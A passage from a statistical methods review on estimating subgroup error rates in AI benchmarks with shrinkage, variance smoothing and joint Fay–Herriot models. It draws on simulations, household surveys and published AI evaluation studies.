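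The method takes little computation and suits benchmarks whose variances follow a clear pattern. Like pooling, it treats the resulting variances as known, so the reported errors leave out any remaining differences between subgroups. It also takes some skill to apply. Wakefield and colleagues decided against it for household surveys in poorer countries because good features are scarce there and statistical offices need a method that runs automatically for many health indicators.

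### Phantom data

As an alternative, they add a small imaginary sample, which they call phantom data, wherever a variance is zero or undefined. For independent pass/fail tests, this amounts to using a beta prior. For clustered data, they add one phantom cluster and apply the usual variance formula to the enlarged sample. They do not use the variance of the beta posterior, because it ignores the clustering.

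Wakefield and colleagues add a phantom cluster when an area's sampling stratum contains only one cluster, or when all of a district's clusters have the same rate. In the Zambian survey, each phantom cluster had an average survey weight and the national rate of wasting for its type of area (3.8% for rural and 4.9% for urban).

The scale of the analysis matters a lot. If a subgroup has 8 templates with 5 runs each and no failures, adding a ninth template with a failure rate of 0.10 makes the estimated rate 0.011, with a standard error also of 0.011. If the evaluator uses these figures directly in the Fay–Herriot formula with τ² = 0.0025, the direct estimate gets a weight of 0.95 and the final estimate is 0.015. The added template makes the variance nonzero, but it is still far too small.

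Wakefield and colleagues instead model the log-odds, where the same standard error becomes about 1.0. The between-subgroup variance on that scale is about 0.31, so the weight falls to 0.23. The final estimate is 0.061, close to the 0.072 from the pooled design effect on the same data.

In the simulated surveys described earlier, Wakefield and colleagues found that repairing only the failed variances brought coverage closest to 80%, but adding phantom clusters everywhere gave the best interval scores. For an 80% interval, this score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, so lower is better. The extra phantom clusters narrowed the intervals by adding information that nobody had collected. Most of the improvement came from districts whose variances had failed. Further simulations did reach 80% coverage, but they used about 100 clusters per district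 and a true rate near 50%, so they are weak evidence about rare failures.

Repairing the variances also reduced a bias in the national rate of wasting. The survey's direct estimate was 4.23%. When Wakefield and colleagues treated the failed districts as missing, the modelled district rates combined to give a national rate of 4.67%, because most of those districts had recorded no cases and the model predicted rates above zero for them. With phantom clusters, the national rate was 4.38%.

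The procedure took less than a minute for Zambia. It suits a benchmark where a few variance estimates are unusable and the rest are reliable. If the evaluator repairs only the unusable estimates, a subgroup where the AI made one error keeps its poor variance estimate. Wakefield and colleagues leave open what share of areas it is reasonable to repair.

### Global-local priors

The global-local prior of Watakajaturaphon and Fúquene-Patiño combines a generalized variance function with the joint model. The fitted function gives the prior mean for each variance, and the product αω_i introduced earlier sets how strongly subgroup i's variance shrinks towards that mean. If a subgroup has eight results, its own variance gets a weight of 0.25 when αω_i is 12 and 0.89 when αω_i is 0.5.

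The sharp peak and heavy tail of the variance prior come from a beta prime distribution for ω_i, with density proportional to ω/(1 + ω)^2.5. The tail falls roughly like 1/σ⁴. Watakajaturaphon and Fúquene-Patiño rejected a gamma prior because it produces no sharp peak. The horseshoe, a popular prior of this type, produces one but pulls variances too strongly towards zero.

They tested the model on simulated data from 30 areas, most with 7 to 20 results. Compared with three earlier joint models, it reduced the mean squared error of the variance estimates by a factor of four to six. The mean squared error of the estimated area means fell by at most 5%, and by about 1% compared with the best of the earlier models. Its 95% intervals had coverage between 94.8% and 95.1%, compared with 92.2% to 94.9% for the earlier models.

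Theory predicts a small gain in the means. The Wang–Fuller term given earlier implies that noisy variances add at most 5.6% to the squared error of a plug-in estimate with ten results, so even knowing the variances exactly could not improve the means much more.

The simulations tested the strong shrinkage but not the treatment of outliers, because the true variances lay on the fitted curve or within about 1% of it. A plain generalized variance function might have done just as well, but the comparison did not include one. The model is also slow to fit, since each analysis used 80,000 rounds of simulation.

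### When error rates and variances are related

Most joint models assume that a subgroup's true error rate is unrelated to its true sampling variance. For the reasons given earlier, this is false for pass/fail results and only roughly true for graded ones. In AI evaluations, the error rate and variance usually rise together. They can also become related if evaluators run more tests where they have already found failures.

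Suppose half the subgroups in a benchmark are easy, with a mean error rate of 0.05 and a sampling variance of 0.001. The other half are hard, with a mean of 0.25 and a sampling variance of 0.005. Within each half, the true rates have a variance of 0.0025. The evaluator knows every sampling variance exactly but does not know which subgroups are hard, so they fit one common mean.

With many subgroups, the moment equation gives a common mean of 0.137 and a τ² of 0.0123. The next table compares this fit with one that uses a separate mean for each half.

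| Subgroups | True mean | Average estimate, common mean | Typical error, common mean | Typical error, separate means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.217 | 0.062 | 0.041 |

The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error. For the hard subgroups, which a safety evaluator most wants to find, assuming independence more than doubles the squared error and makes the estimates 0.033 too low on average. Better variance estimates would not help, because the variances here are already exact. If the evaluator had to estimate them, a common variance prior would add a second error by pulling the hard subgroups' variances down towards those of the easy ones.

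The easiest remedy is to find the feature that causes the relationship between the means and the variances. If the evaluator can label tasks as easy or hard, or has an earlier model's error rates, they can include that feature in the regressions for both. The means and variances then need to be independent only in the differences that the feature doesn't explain.

When the cause is unknown, the evaluator can use the variance itself to help estimate the mean. Weinstein and colleagues divide the subgroups into bins with similar variances and apply a James–Stein estimator within each bin. They suggest bins of equal width on the log scale, with the number of bins equal to the cube root of the number of subgroups, or four bins for a hundred subgroups. If the variances are known, this method's total expected squared error is never larger than that of the direct estimates.

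In an extreme example, Weinstein and colleagues set each true mean equal to its sampling variance, which varied uniformly between 0.1 and 1. The best normal-prior estimate with a common mean had an expected squared error of 0.054, about a tenth of the direct estimates' 0.55. An ideal estimate that uses the relationship has no error, because knowing the variance gives the mean. Shrinkage that assumes means and variances are independent loses this information but can still greatly reduce average error.

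Their test on real data used first-half batting averages from the 2005 baseball season to predict second-half averages. Better hitters tend to bat more often, so their averages are less noisy. For all players together, the squared error from binning was 30% of that from the unshrunken averages, compared with 42% for a method with a common normal prior. When they analysed pitchers and other players separately, binning did worse than the normal-prior method, with 18% against 12% for pitchers and 33% against 29% for the others. Separating the two groups had already removed much of the relationship between times at bat and batting average. For non-pitchers, however, binning was clearly better when they shuffled each player's hits between the two halves of the season, so a real change in performance may explain part of its poor result.

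Binning by s_i² would be a mistake for pass/fail tests. Subgroups with ten tests and no failures would all fall into the bin with zero variance, where the mean is also zero, so their estimates would stay at zero. The baseball study avoided this by transforming each average to

arcsin √[(hits + 1/4)/(at-bats + 1/2)],

which has a variance of about 1/(4 × at-bats) whatever the true average is. On this scale, B and C would have the same variance of 1/40. The bins then reflect the number of tests instead of the luck of the results, although the approximation is rough when failures are rare and tests are few.

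### Learning the joint distribution

Nonparametric empirical Bayes methods estimate how means and variances vary together without choosing a formula for the prior. They build on Tweedie's formula, which gives the posterior mean when every subgroup has the same known variance σ²:

y_i + σ² f′(y_i)/f(y_i).

Here f is the density of the direct estimates across all subgroups. The formula works because f is an average of normal curves centred on the possible true rates θ. Differentiating one of those curves multiplies it by (θ − y)/σ², so f′(y)/f(y) is the posterior average of (θ − y)/σ². Multiplying by σ² and adding y gives the posterior mean. If more subgroups lie just below y_i than just above it, f has a negative slope there and the formula lowers the estimate. When f is normal, the result is the Fay–Herriot estimate.

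Banerjee, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data*, extended the formula to unknown and unequal variances. Zhao and Sugasawa (2026), in *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances*, use an equivalent form. Let f(y, s²) now be the joint density of the direct estimates and their estimated variances, and let f_y and f_s be its slopes in the two directions. With d degrees of freedom per subgroup, the estimate is

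y_i + d s_i² f_y / [(d − 2)f − 2s_i² f_s].

It has the same structure as Tweedie's formula, with σ² replaced by a steadied variance:

d s_i² / [d − 2 − 2s_i² f_s/f].

Suppose every subgroup has a true sampling variance of 0.010 and one subgroup's estimate is 0.002, with 7 degrees of freedom. Such low estimates are rare, so the density rises steeply there, and s_i² f_s/f equals 1.8. The steadied variance is 7 × 0.002/(5 − 3.6) = 0.010, the true value. This correction comes from the density of the other subgroups' results and requires no assumption about the prior.

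Because f is a joint density, the slope f_y can differ between noisy and precise subgroups. In the example with easy and hard subgroups, the noisier ones would therefore shrink towards a higher rate. But the formula minimises squared error divided by σ_i², so estimation errors in noisy subgroups count for less. This may not suit an evaluator who is looking for weak subgroups.

Estimating the slopes is the difficult part. Zhao and Sugasawa smooth the observed pairs of y_i and log s_i² with a kernel density estimate, take slopes from small differences, and set a minimum for the denominator so that the estimate cannot become too large. Banerjee and colleagues estimate the slopes of log f directly by solving an optimisation problem, and their formula requires more than three results per subgroup.

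The formula gives only a point estimate. For intervals, Zhao and Sugasawa use the same density to calculate the posterior's moment generating function, which determines the whole distribution. They then look for the most spread-out distribution, on a grid of 100 points, that matches this function at six values.

Banerjee and colleagues compared their method with one that estimates the joint prior by nonparametric maximum likelihood, using simulations with 1,000 units and 10 to 20 results per unit. In four of the five settings where means and variances were related, their method had lower error throughout, and the other method's error was sometimes 1.6 times that of an ideal estimator. In the fifth, their method did worse when the true means clustered tightly around two values for each variance, as they might in a benchmark with distinct easy and hard tasks.

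In simulations with 500 or 1,000 units, Zhao and Sugasawa's flexible method generally had the lowest point-estimate error, and its advantage grew as the true distribution became more complicated. Its 95% intervals had average coverage between 95% and 99%. Compared with the intervals from a parametric method that also shrinks both means and variances, they were 6% to 9% longer with 10 degrees of freedom and 4% to 10% shorter with 20. The flexible method therefore needs more data per subgroup before its intervals become shorter than the parametric method's.

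They also report lower errors on baseball data from 891 players, but this test is less convincing. They took each player's average over the full dataset as the true value, and that average includes the results used to make the estimate. This favours methods that shrink less.

Few AI benchmarks meet these requirements. Fifty subgroups are too few to estimate a two-dimensional density well, and unequal sample sizes add a third dimension. Neither formula includes a regression on known features. The methods also do not suit independent pass/fail tests, because the pairs (y_i, s_i²) all lie on one curve when every subgroup has the same number of tests, and so have no joint density.

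### Matching the method to the data

| Data | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pass/fail tests | Beta-binomial model | Needs a suitable prior for the error rates |
| Pass/fail tests in clusters | Pooled design effect | Assumes similar correlation in every subgroup |
| Graded scores with similar spread, up to about 25 per subgroup | Pooled variance divided by n_i | Wrong for a subgroup with unusual spread |
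| Variances that follow known features | Generalized variance function | Treats the fitted variances as exact |
| A few zero or undefined variances among reliable ones | Phantom data on the log-odds scale | Leaves other poor variance estimates alone |
| Graded scores whose spread differs for no known reason | Joint model with an inverse-gamma prior | Assumes rates and variances are unrelated |
| Variances that mostly follow a fitted function, with a few outliers | Global-local prior | Slow, and barely tested on outliers |
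| Rates and variances related through a known feature | That feature in both regressions | Misses any relationship that remains |
| Related for unknown reasons, with well-known variances | James–Stein estimates within variance bins | Poor if the bins reflect luck |
| Related for unknown reasons, with 500 or more subgroups and at least 10 graded results in each | Generalized Tweedie formula | Needs far more subgroups than most benchmarks have |

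## What the joint model gained in simulations and surveys

Joint models have helped most when each subgroup had fewer than about ten results. In simulations with samples that small, they made the estimates somewhat more accurate and brought the intervals closer to their stated coverage. With about a hundred results per subgroup, they changed almost nothing. Some of the largest published gains seem implausibly large, and a simpler method did better in a comparison with Canadian census figures.

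### Thirty areas with seven results each

Sugasawa and colleagues simulated 30 areas with seven normally distributed results each, and repeated the simulation 2,000 times. The true means had variance τ² = 1 around a regression line with one feature. The sampling variances averaged about 2.8, so the direct estimates were noisy. These variances tended to rise with the feature in the first setting and were spread evenly between 0.5 and 5 in the second.

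The table gives the mean squared errors of four methods. The flat prior is You and Chapman's approach, which does not shrink the variances.

| Setting | Variance method | Error of means | Error of variances | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances rise with the feature | Flat prior | 1.275 | 3.894 | 93.2% |
| | Shrinkage | 1.120 | 2.325 | 95.6% |
| | Shrinkage using the feature | 1.102 | 2.087 | 95.3% |
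| | Maiti and colleagues | 1.149 | 4.442 | – |
| Variances unrelated to the feature | Flat prior | 1.185 | 2.630 | 93.0% |
| | Shrinkage | 1.043 | 1.144 | 95.2% |
| | Shrinkage using the feature | 1.053 | 1.845 | 95.5% |
| | Maiti and colleagues | 1.001 | 2.849 | – |

Shrinking the variances reduced the error of the means by 12% in both settings. It also raised coverage from about 93% to just over 95% for the 95% intervals, and from just under 98% to just over 99% for the 99% intervals. The variance estimates improved much more, by 40% and 57%. Adding the feature to the variance prior helped a little when the feature mattered and reduced accuracy by 1% when it did not.

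Maiti and colleagues' method had the lowest error for the means in the second setting, but its variance estimates were the worst in both settings. Its estimates were also more biased, with average biases of 0.41 and 0.27, compared with about 0.04 for the other methods.

Every method in the table did worse than an evaluator who knew the regression coefficients, ignored each area's own results and reported the regression line's prediction for each area. That evaluator's mean squared error would be exactly τ² = 1.

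The comparison is slightly unfair because the methods had to estimate the coefficients. If the variances are unrelated to the feature, an ordinary least-squares line with p coefficients, fitted to m areas with an average sampling variance of σ̄², has an expected squared error of

τ² + (p/m)(σ̄² − τ²).

With two coefficients and 30 areas, this is 1 + (2/30)(2.75 − 1) = 1.12 in the second setting. A similar calculation gives about 1.13 in the first. The joint model therefore did about as well as a regression line in the first setting and 7% better in the second, while the flat-prior model did worse than the line in both. If all the parameters and sampling variances were known, the best possible error in the second setting would be 0.69. Thirty noisy areas were too few to achieve most of that improvement. An evaluator testing a joint model should include the fitted line as a baseline, because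 a joint model can beat another shrinkage method without beating the line.

### Gains of up to 24%

Maiti and colleagues report larger gains in a simulation with 36 or 180 areas and 9, 18 or 40 results per area. The sampling variance was 1 in a third of the areas, 4 in another third and 16 in the rest. The simulation had a common mean and no features, and τ² was 0.5, 1 or 4. They generated 10,000 datasets for each combination and compared their model with Wang and Fuller's method, which uses each area's own variance estimate and corrects only the reported error.

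The next table gives the mean squared errors for 36 areas with nine results each.

| τ² | Sampling variance | Joint model | Wang and Fuller's method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.422 | 0.491 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.587 | 0.770 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.648 | 0.841 | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.846 | 0.859 | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.179 | 2.293 | 5% |
| 4 | 16 | 3.535 | 3.853 | 8% |

The paper reports its largest reduction in error as 31%, but the correct figure is 24%. The 31% comes from dividing the larger error by the smaller, which gives 1.313. With 180 areas and 18 results in each, the gain at τ² = 4 was below 2% for every group. The joint model did slightly worse in two cases, by 3% and 1%, both with 40 results per area, τ² = 0.5 and a sampling variance of 16.

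The joint model also estimated its own error more accurately. On average, its estimates of squared error ranged from 8% too low to 21% too high, while those from Wang and Fuller's method were up to 47% too high.

Dass and colleagues used nearly the same design and found one case where the joint model did clearly worse. With 36 areas, nine results per area and τ² = 4, its error was 9% higher than that of Wang and Fuller's method for the areas with a sampling variance of 1. The common variance prior pulled these small variances up towards those of the noisier areas, so the model gave precise direct estimates too little weight. This could also happen in a benchmark that mixes very consistent task types with erratic ones.

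### Was τ² already known?

The reductions are largest where τ² is small and hard to estimate, so the results depend on how well each method estimated it. At τ² = 0.5 with 36 areas and nine results per area, Maiti and colleagues report that their estimates of τ² averaged 0.536 with a standard deviation of 0.050, which is smaller than the data should allow.

Suppose the evaluator knows the common mean and all the sampling variances. Each y_i is then normal with variance τ² + σ_i², and provides an amount of information about τ² equal to

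1 / [2(τ² + σ_i²)²].

There are 12 areas in each group, so the total information at τ² = 0.5 is

(12/2) × (1/1.5² + 1/4.5² + 1/16.5²) = 2.985.

Under the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least one over the information. The standard deviation here must therefore be at least √(1/2.985) = 0.58, nearly twelve times the published figure. Having to estimate the sampling variances as well cannot lower this minimum.

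The number of subgroups also limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate τ². Even if the evaluator knew all 36 true means and estimated τ² by their average squared distance from the common mean, the estimate would have a standard deviation of τ²√(2/36), or 0.118.

| τ² | Published standard deviation | Limit if every θ_i were known | Limit if every σ_i² were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.118 | 0.58 |
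| 1 | 0.144 | 0.236 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.853 | 0.943 | 1.69 |

The published figures are below both limits in all three rows and in the other three designs. This precision cannot be explained by the kind of bias that would give a method a standard deviation of zero if it always returned 0.5, because the average estimate rose from 0.536 to 1.087 as the true τ² rose from 0.5 to 1.

Maiti and colleagues note that τ² is usually hard to estimate when it is small, and suggest that using the joint distribution of y_i and s_i² may have helped. But s_i² gives information only about the sampling variance, and the bound already assumes that the sampling variances are known.

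One possible explanation is that the fitting algorithm started at the true value of τ² and stopped early. The EM algorithm converges slowly when sampling noise is large. At τ² = 0.5, each round closes only about 4% of the remaining distance to the maximum likelihood estimate. With known sampling variances, two rounds from the true value would give standard deviations of about 0.05, 0.14 and 0.89 in the three rows, close to the published ones. The paper does not report this explanation. It is an inference from the published figures, and other errors could produce a similar pattern.

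The errors of the area means also suggest that τ² may have been in effect known. If τ² and the sampling variances were known, and the common mean were estimated as precisely as the paper reports, the mean squared errors at τ² = 0.5 would be 0.41, 0.57 and 0.64, close to the published 0.42, 0.59 and 0.65. This may explain part of the gain over Wang and Fuller's method, which had to estimate τ² from the data.

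For the same design at τ² = 1, Dass and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.333, more than twice the 0.144 that Maiti and colleagues found. Their figure is still less than half the limit of 0.75, so the same caution applies to their results. Their 95% intervals for the noisiest areas at τ² = 1 had an average length of 4.4, compared with 7.4 for Wang and Fuller's method, and both had about 95% coverage. The length would be 3.8 if every parameter and sampling variance were known, and a method that really had to estimate τ² from 36 noisy areas would be unlikely to come so close to that.

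Sugasawa and colleagues' 12% is a safer guide to what an evaluator could expect, because both models they compared estimated τ² with the same prior.

### Double-shrinkage intervals

Better variance estimates may do more for the intervals than for the estimates themselves. Hwang, Qiu and Zhao (2009), in *Empirical Bayes confidence intervals shrinking both means and variances*, developed intervals for studies that measure thousands of genes with only a few samples of each. They first shrink each log s_i² towards the average of the others to get a steadier variance σ̂_i², and use it in the usual formula for the weight ŵ_i. The interval is centred on the usual shrunken estimate. In Dass and colleagues' description of the method, its half-width is the square root of

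ŵ_iσ̂_i² × (t² − c − log ŵ_i).

Here t is the usual cutoff from Student's t distribution, and c is a small correction for taking logarithms, about −0.15 with eight results. An ordinary shrunken interval would use 1.96² instead of the bracket. The bracket is always larger, which protects against errors in the estimated parameters.

For a subgroup with eight graded answers, s_i² = σ̂_i² = 0.010 and an estimated τ² of 0.0025, ŵ_i is 0.20. An interval from the subgroup's own data extends 0.24 either side of the direct estimate. The double-shrinkage interval extends 0.12 either side of the shrunken estimate, and the ordinary shrunken interval extends 0.09.

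Hwang and colleagues found that their intervals had higher coverage than t intervals and were shorter on average. They were also shorter on average than intervals that shrink only the means, and never longer than those that shrink only the variances. Casella and Hwang (2012), in *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures*, report that the improvement was up to 50% in simulations. By contrast, they say, a better variance estimate improves the original James–Stein point estimator only slightly.

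The coverage here is an average over subgroups whose true means follow the assumed prior. Casella and Hwang explain that no interval for a single mean can be both shorter and more reliable than the usual one for every possible true value. The improvement comes with lower coverage for subgroups far from the regression line. If the subgroup in the example has a true error rate 0.15 above the line, or three standard deviations under the prior, the double-shrinkage interval covers that rate only about 53% of the time, even with the correct variance, and the ordinary shrunken interval covers it about 5% of the time. An evaluator looking for an unusually bad subgroup therefore can't count on 95% coverage for that subgroup.

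Double-shrinkage intervals did less well in Dass and colleagues' simulation. With 36 areas, nine results per area and τ² = 1, their average length ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 and their coverage from 98% to 99%. The coverage was high enough, but the intervals were longer than necessary. The joint model's intervals were much shorter, though the doubts about τ² apply to that comparison too.

### Spending in Japan and corn in Iowa

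The true values in real surveys are usually unknown, so comparing models can show whether the choice of model matters but not which model is right. Sugasawa and colleagues analysed average household spending on education in the capitals of Japan's 47 prefectures, with about 100 households in each. The joint model and the flat-prior model gave almost the same estimates of spending and similar estimates of the sampling variances.

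The two models agreed partly because of an assumption about degrees of freedom. Sugasawa and colleagues calculated each sampling variance from the same city's November figures over ten years, but gave it about 99 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of households. If the calculation used ten yearly averages, there were only about nine, and the variance estimates were much noisier than 99 would imply. With 99 degrees of freedom, the default prior barely changes a variance estimate, so the two models' results could differ only slightly.

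Their other example uses the Iowa corn data, with three to five sampled segments per county. The flat-prior intervals were clearly shorter, especially in Franklin County, where the three sampled segments happened to have similar values. The estimated standard error there was 5.7 hectares, compared with 12 to 54 in the other counties. Sugasawa and colleagues consider the short interval unreliable, which is consistent with the flat prior's low coverage in their simulation.

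In Dass and colleagues' analysis of the same counties, Franklin County's direct estimate was 158.6 hectares of corn per segment. A method that treated the county's small estimated variance as the true variance gave an interval from 147 to 168, while their joint model gave an estimate of 131.8 and an interval from 104 to 159. The joint estimate is close to the 130 hectares predicted by the fitted regression line, so the county's own results had little influence on it. The joint intervals were about 55 hectares wide in all four counties with three segments, although the estimated standard errors there ranged from 5.7 to 54.

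Such strong pooling is reasonable if the differences in s_i² are mostly noise, as they may well be with three segments. But eight counties provide little evidence about either the line or τ² when there are three regression coefficients to estimate. If Franklin does grow unusually large amounts of corn, the joint estimate is badly wrong.

Sugasawa and colleagues also compared the models using the deviance information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for complexity (lower is better). On the Japanese data, the flat prior scored 558 and the joint model 700. On the Iowa data, the flat prior scored −7 and the joint model −14. They interpret this as evidence that shrinking the variances is useful with small samples but unnecessary with large ones.

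These values are not comparable because the criterion was calculated over different parameters. For the joint model, the parameters were β, τ² and the scale γ of the variance prior, so the likelihood averaged over the unknown sampling variances. For the flat prior, they were β, τ² and every individual sampling variance. The joint model's value measures how well a common distribution explains all the variances, while the flat prior's value measures how well the model fits after each variance has adapted to its own data. The difference between the values therefore reflects both the prior and the change in what the criterion measures. The simulated coverage is better evidence for shrinking variances in small samples.

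The criterion is still useful for comparing versions of the joint model that have the same parameters. The default prior constants scored better on it than two alternatives in both datasets, although the choice hardly changed the area estimates.

### Unemployment rates checked against a census

In a test from Statistics Canada, *Small area estimation using Fay-Herriot area level model with sampling variance smoothing* (You, 2022) estimated unemployment rates in 117 Canadian cities and towns from the May 2016 Labour Force Survey, using the rate of employment insurance claims as a feature. It then compared the estimates with that year's census, which is a good outside reference. The next table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the census rate, for all areas and for areas above each of two minimum sample sizes.

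| Method | All 117 areas | 92 areas with at least 5 responses | 79 areas with at least 7 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 26.3% | 21.6% | 18.1% |
| Fay–Herriot, plug-in variances | 17.1% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| Joint model, flat prior | 14.8% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| Joint model, inverse-gamma prior | 13.7% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Joint model, log-normal prior | 13.5% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Fay–Herriot, smoothed variances | 11.8% | 11.6% | 11.3% |

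The joint models had clearly lower error than the model with plug-in variances when the smallest areas were included. With the inverse-gamma prior of Sugasawa and colleagues, the average error was 20% lower over all 117 areas, but only 4% lower over the 92 largest and 2% over the 79 largest. The two models that shrink the variances did better than the one with a flat prior in every comparison.

The best method was an ordinary Fay–Herriot model, which is simpler than any of the joint models. Its variances came from a generalized variance function with the log of the sample size as the only feature. It probably worked well because sample size explained most of the real differences between the areas' variances. The inverse-gamma prior also allows for sample size, but with its default shape it still gives a weight of 0.71 to the noisy variance estimate from a subgroup with five results. The smoothed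 variances give that estimate almost no weight. A joint model with a stronger prior might have done as well, but You's study did not test one.

The same data suggest that most of the model-based methods gave standard errors that were too small. If errors are normally distributed, their average absolute size is about 0.8 standard errors. The direct estimates fit this almost exactly, since their average error of 26.3% implies a standard error of 33%, and the survey's figure was 32.9%. For the inverse-gamma joint model, an average error of 13.7% implies a standard error of about 17%, but the model's figure was 12.2%. If the shortfall were the same in every area, the model's 95% intervals would cover the census rate only about 84% of the time.

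The smoothed Fay–Herriot model was also overconfident. Its estimated uncertainty was 11.6% in the Bayesian version and 8.7% in the empirical Bayes version, compared with 15% and 16% when calculated from the errors. Better sampling variances may not fix this, because a poor regression line or an underestimated τ² would also cause overconfidence. The calculation is rough, but it illustrates that good coverage in simulations depends on data that follow the model.

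You's joint models also omit the link between a proportion and its sampling variance. Gao and Wakefield (2022) built that link into a joint model in *A spatial variance-smoothing area level model for small area estimation*. Their prior for the log variance is centred on a function of the area's true proportion, so a change in the estimated proportion also changes the expected variance. They applied the model to measles vaccination in Nigeria and HIV prevalence in Malawi. In simulations, they found that the model's intervals "may help correct for undercoverage" by the standard Fay–Herriot method. This model is a closer match for clustered pass/fail tests than the others in this section.

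### How the gain depends on sample size

The table gives a rough limit on how much better variance estimates can help. It uses the Wang–Fuller term for normal results at its worst case, a weight of one half, and treats τ² and the regression line as known. The last column compares the average t interval from a subgroup's own data with the interval the evaluator could use if the variance were known, before any shrinkage of the mean.

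| Results per subgroup | Largest reduction in squared error | Reduction in interval length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 25% |
| 8 | 7% | 14% |
| 15 | 3% | 7% |
| 30 | 2% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |

The joint model can improve both the means and the intervals when there are fewer than about ten results. Sugasawa and colleagues found a 12% reduction with seven results, which is above the table's limit of what would be about 8%. Noisy variances also distort the estimates of τ² and the regression line, and they compared against a flat prior, not a plug-in variance. You's results fit this pattern, since most of the benefit came from areas with fewer than five responses.

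When each subgroup has about 10 to 30 results, a joint model improves the estimated means only a little, so the case for using it depends on its intervals. An evaluator who only needs a total error across subgroups could use plug-in variances with this many results if the scores are roughly normal.

With about a hundred independent results per subgroup, a joint model improves the means and intervals too little to justify using it. However, the gain depends on the degrees of freedom, so a hundred runs of eight templates belong near the top of the table, with the small samples. With five results per subgroup, a joint model can improve the estimates most, but there is also the least evidence for choosing the variance prior. In the Iowa data, that choice moved one county's estimate by more than 20 hectares.

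## Shrinkage methods tried on AI evaluations

Studies of AI evaluations have generally found that shrinkage makes estimates of subgroup error rates more accurate. The largest gains came from good predictors of each subgroup's rate, such as an automatic grader's scores or the results of earlier models. The four studies that shrink AI test results use either a separate plug-in variance for each subgroup or one pooled variance for all subgroups. None gives the sampling variances a prior distribution, so they provide no direct evidence about joint models of means and variances.

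### A separate variance for each subgroup

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of four small language models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b, on a dozen multiple-choice datasets. Each subgroup was one model's answers on one topic, and a dataset had between 40 and more than 200 subgroups. They drew 1,000 small samples from each dataset and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full dataset.

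Their method is a Fay–Herriot model with a more flexible regression. Boosted decision trees predict each subgroup's rate from features such as the model's confidence and the text of the questions. The sampling variance is the plug-in value y_i(1 − y_i)/n_i, and the estimate of τ² is the average of

(y_i − prediction)² − s_i²,

or zero if that average is negative. This formula subtracts the variances, whereas the moment equation given earlier divides by them. Noise in s_i² therefore does not push τ² upwards, although a plug-in variance that is too small on average still does.

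On average, the mean squared error was 30% lower than for the direct estimates and 20% lower than for the regression alone. The 95% intervals were 20% narrower than the direct ones, and their coverage was at least 90% on most datasets. These intervals guarantee coverage only on average over subgroups. Their half-width is w_is_i times a cutoff above 1.96, which allows for the bias that shrinkage introduces. The average coverage holds even if the true rates do not follow a normal distribution, but it can fail if the sampling variance is wrong, and a subgroup without failures, like C, still gets an interval of zero width.

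Plug-in variances do the least harm when error rates are near one half. At an error rate of 0.50, a variance estimate from ten tests has a relative standard deviation of 15%, compared with 86% at 0.10. At 0.50, the error in the variance estimate is also uncorrelated with the error in the estimated rate. Small models probably failed often on many of these questions, so good results on these data may not carry over to safety tests, where failures are rare.

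The published errors also indicate how much of the possible gain the method achieved. If the regression's squared error is r times the direct estimate's, and the two errors are independent, then the best weighted average of the two estimates has r/(1 + r) times the direct estimate's squared error. The next table gives each error as a multiple of the direct estimate's.

| Data | Type of score | Regression alone | Shrinkage | Best weighted average |
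|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 10 per subgroup | Pass/fail | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Multiple choice, 20 per subgroup | Pass/fail | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Multiple choice, 50 per subgroup | Pass/fail | 1.52 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Pass/fail | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| BIG-bench text generation | Pass/fail | 19.5 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | Graded | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
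| Image captions | Graded | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Shrinkage came close to the best possible error on graded scores (rounding could explain why it appears to beat that limit on captions) but fell well short on pass/fail scores. Bad plug-in variances cannot be the main cause, even though they would produce this pattern, because the shortfall was just as clear with 50 results per subgroup, where the variance estimates are much better. Other possible causes are that the regression learned from only half of the data at a time, and that a single τ² does not account for a regression predicting some subgroups much better than others. The comparison is also rough, since the multiple-choice figures are medians over datasets and the two errors may not be independent.

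On BIG-bench text generation, shrinkage raised the mean squared error from 0.0010 for the direct estimates to 0.0016. The regression was very poor there, with an error of 0.0195, and the direct estimates were already accurate. Even ideal weights would have reduced their error by only about 5%, which is less than poorly chosen weights could have added.

### One variance for all subgroups

In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) use a single pooled variance V for individual results, so each subgroup has a sampling variance of V/n_i. They call this "a strong assumption", but for independent pass/fail tests it leads to about the same weights as the beta-binomial model, as shown earlier. The shrunken estimates can therefore be good even though the subgroups' true variances differ. Intervals based on V/n_i would be less reliable, because this variance is too large for subgroups that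 rarely fail and too small for those with error rates near one half.

SureMap's prior suits subgroups defined by several features at once. With age and sex, for example, it is

θ_i = c + a_age + b_sex + u_i.

All subgroups share the term c, those of the same age share a_age, and those of the same sex share b_sex, while u_i is specific to subgroup i. Each term has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance, and the variance of u_i corresponds to τ². Results for older men help to estimate the rate for older women because both groups share the age term. If age makes no difference, the estimated variance of its term should be close to zero, and the term will have little effect.

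To choose these variances, SureMap minimises Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the squared error without knowing the true rates. The idea is easiest to see for one subgroup that shrinks towards a fixed value M with weight w on its direct estimate. The expected squared error is

w²σ_i² + (1 − w)²(θ_i − M)².

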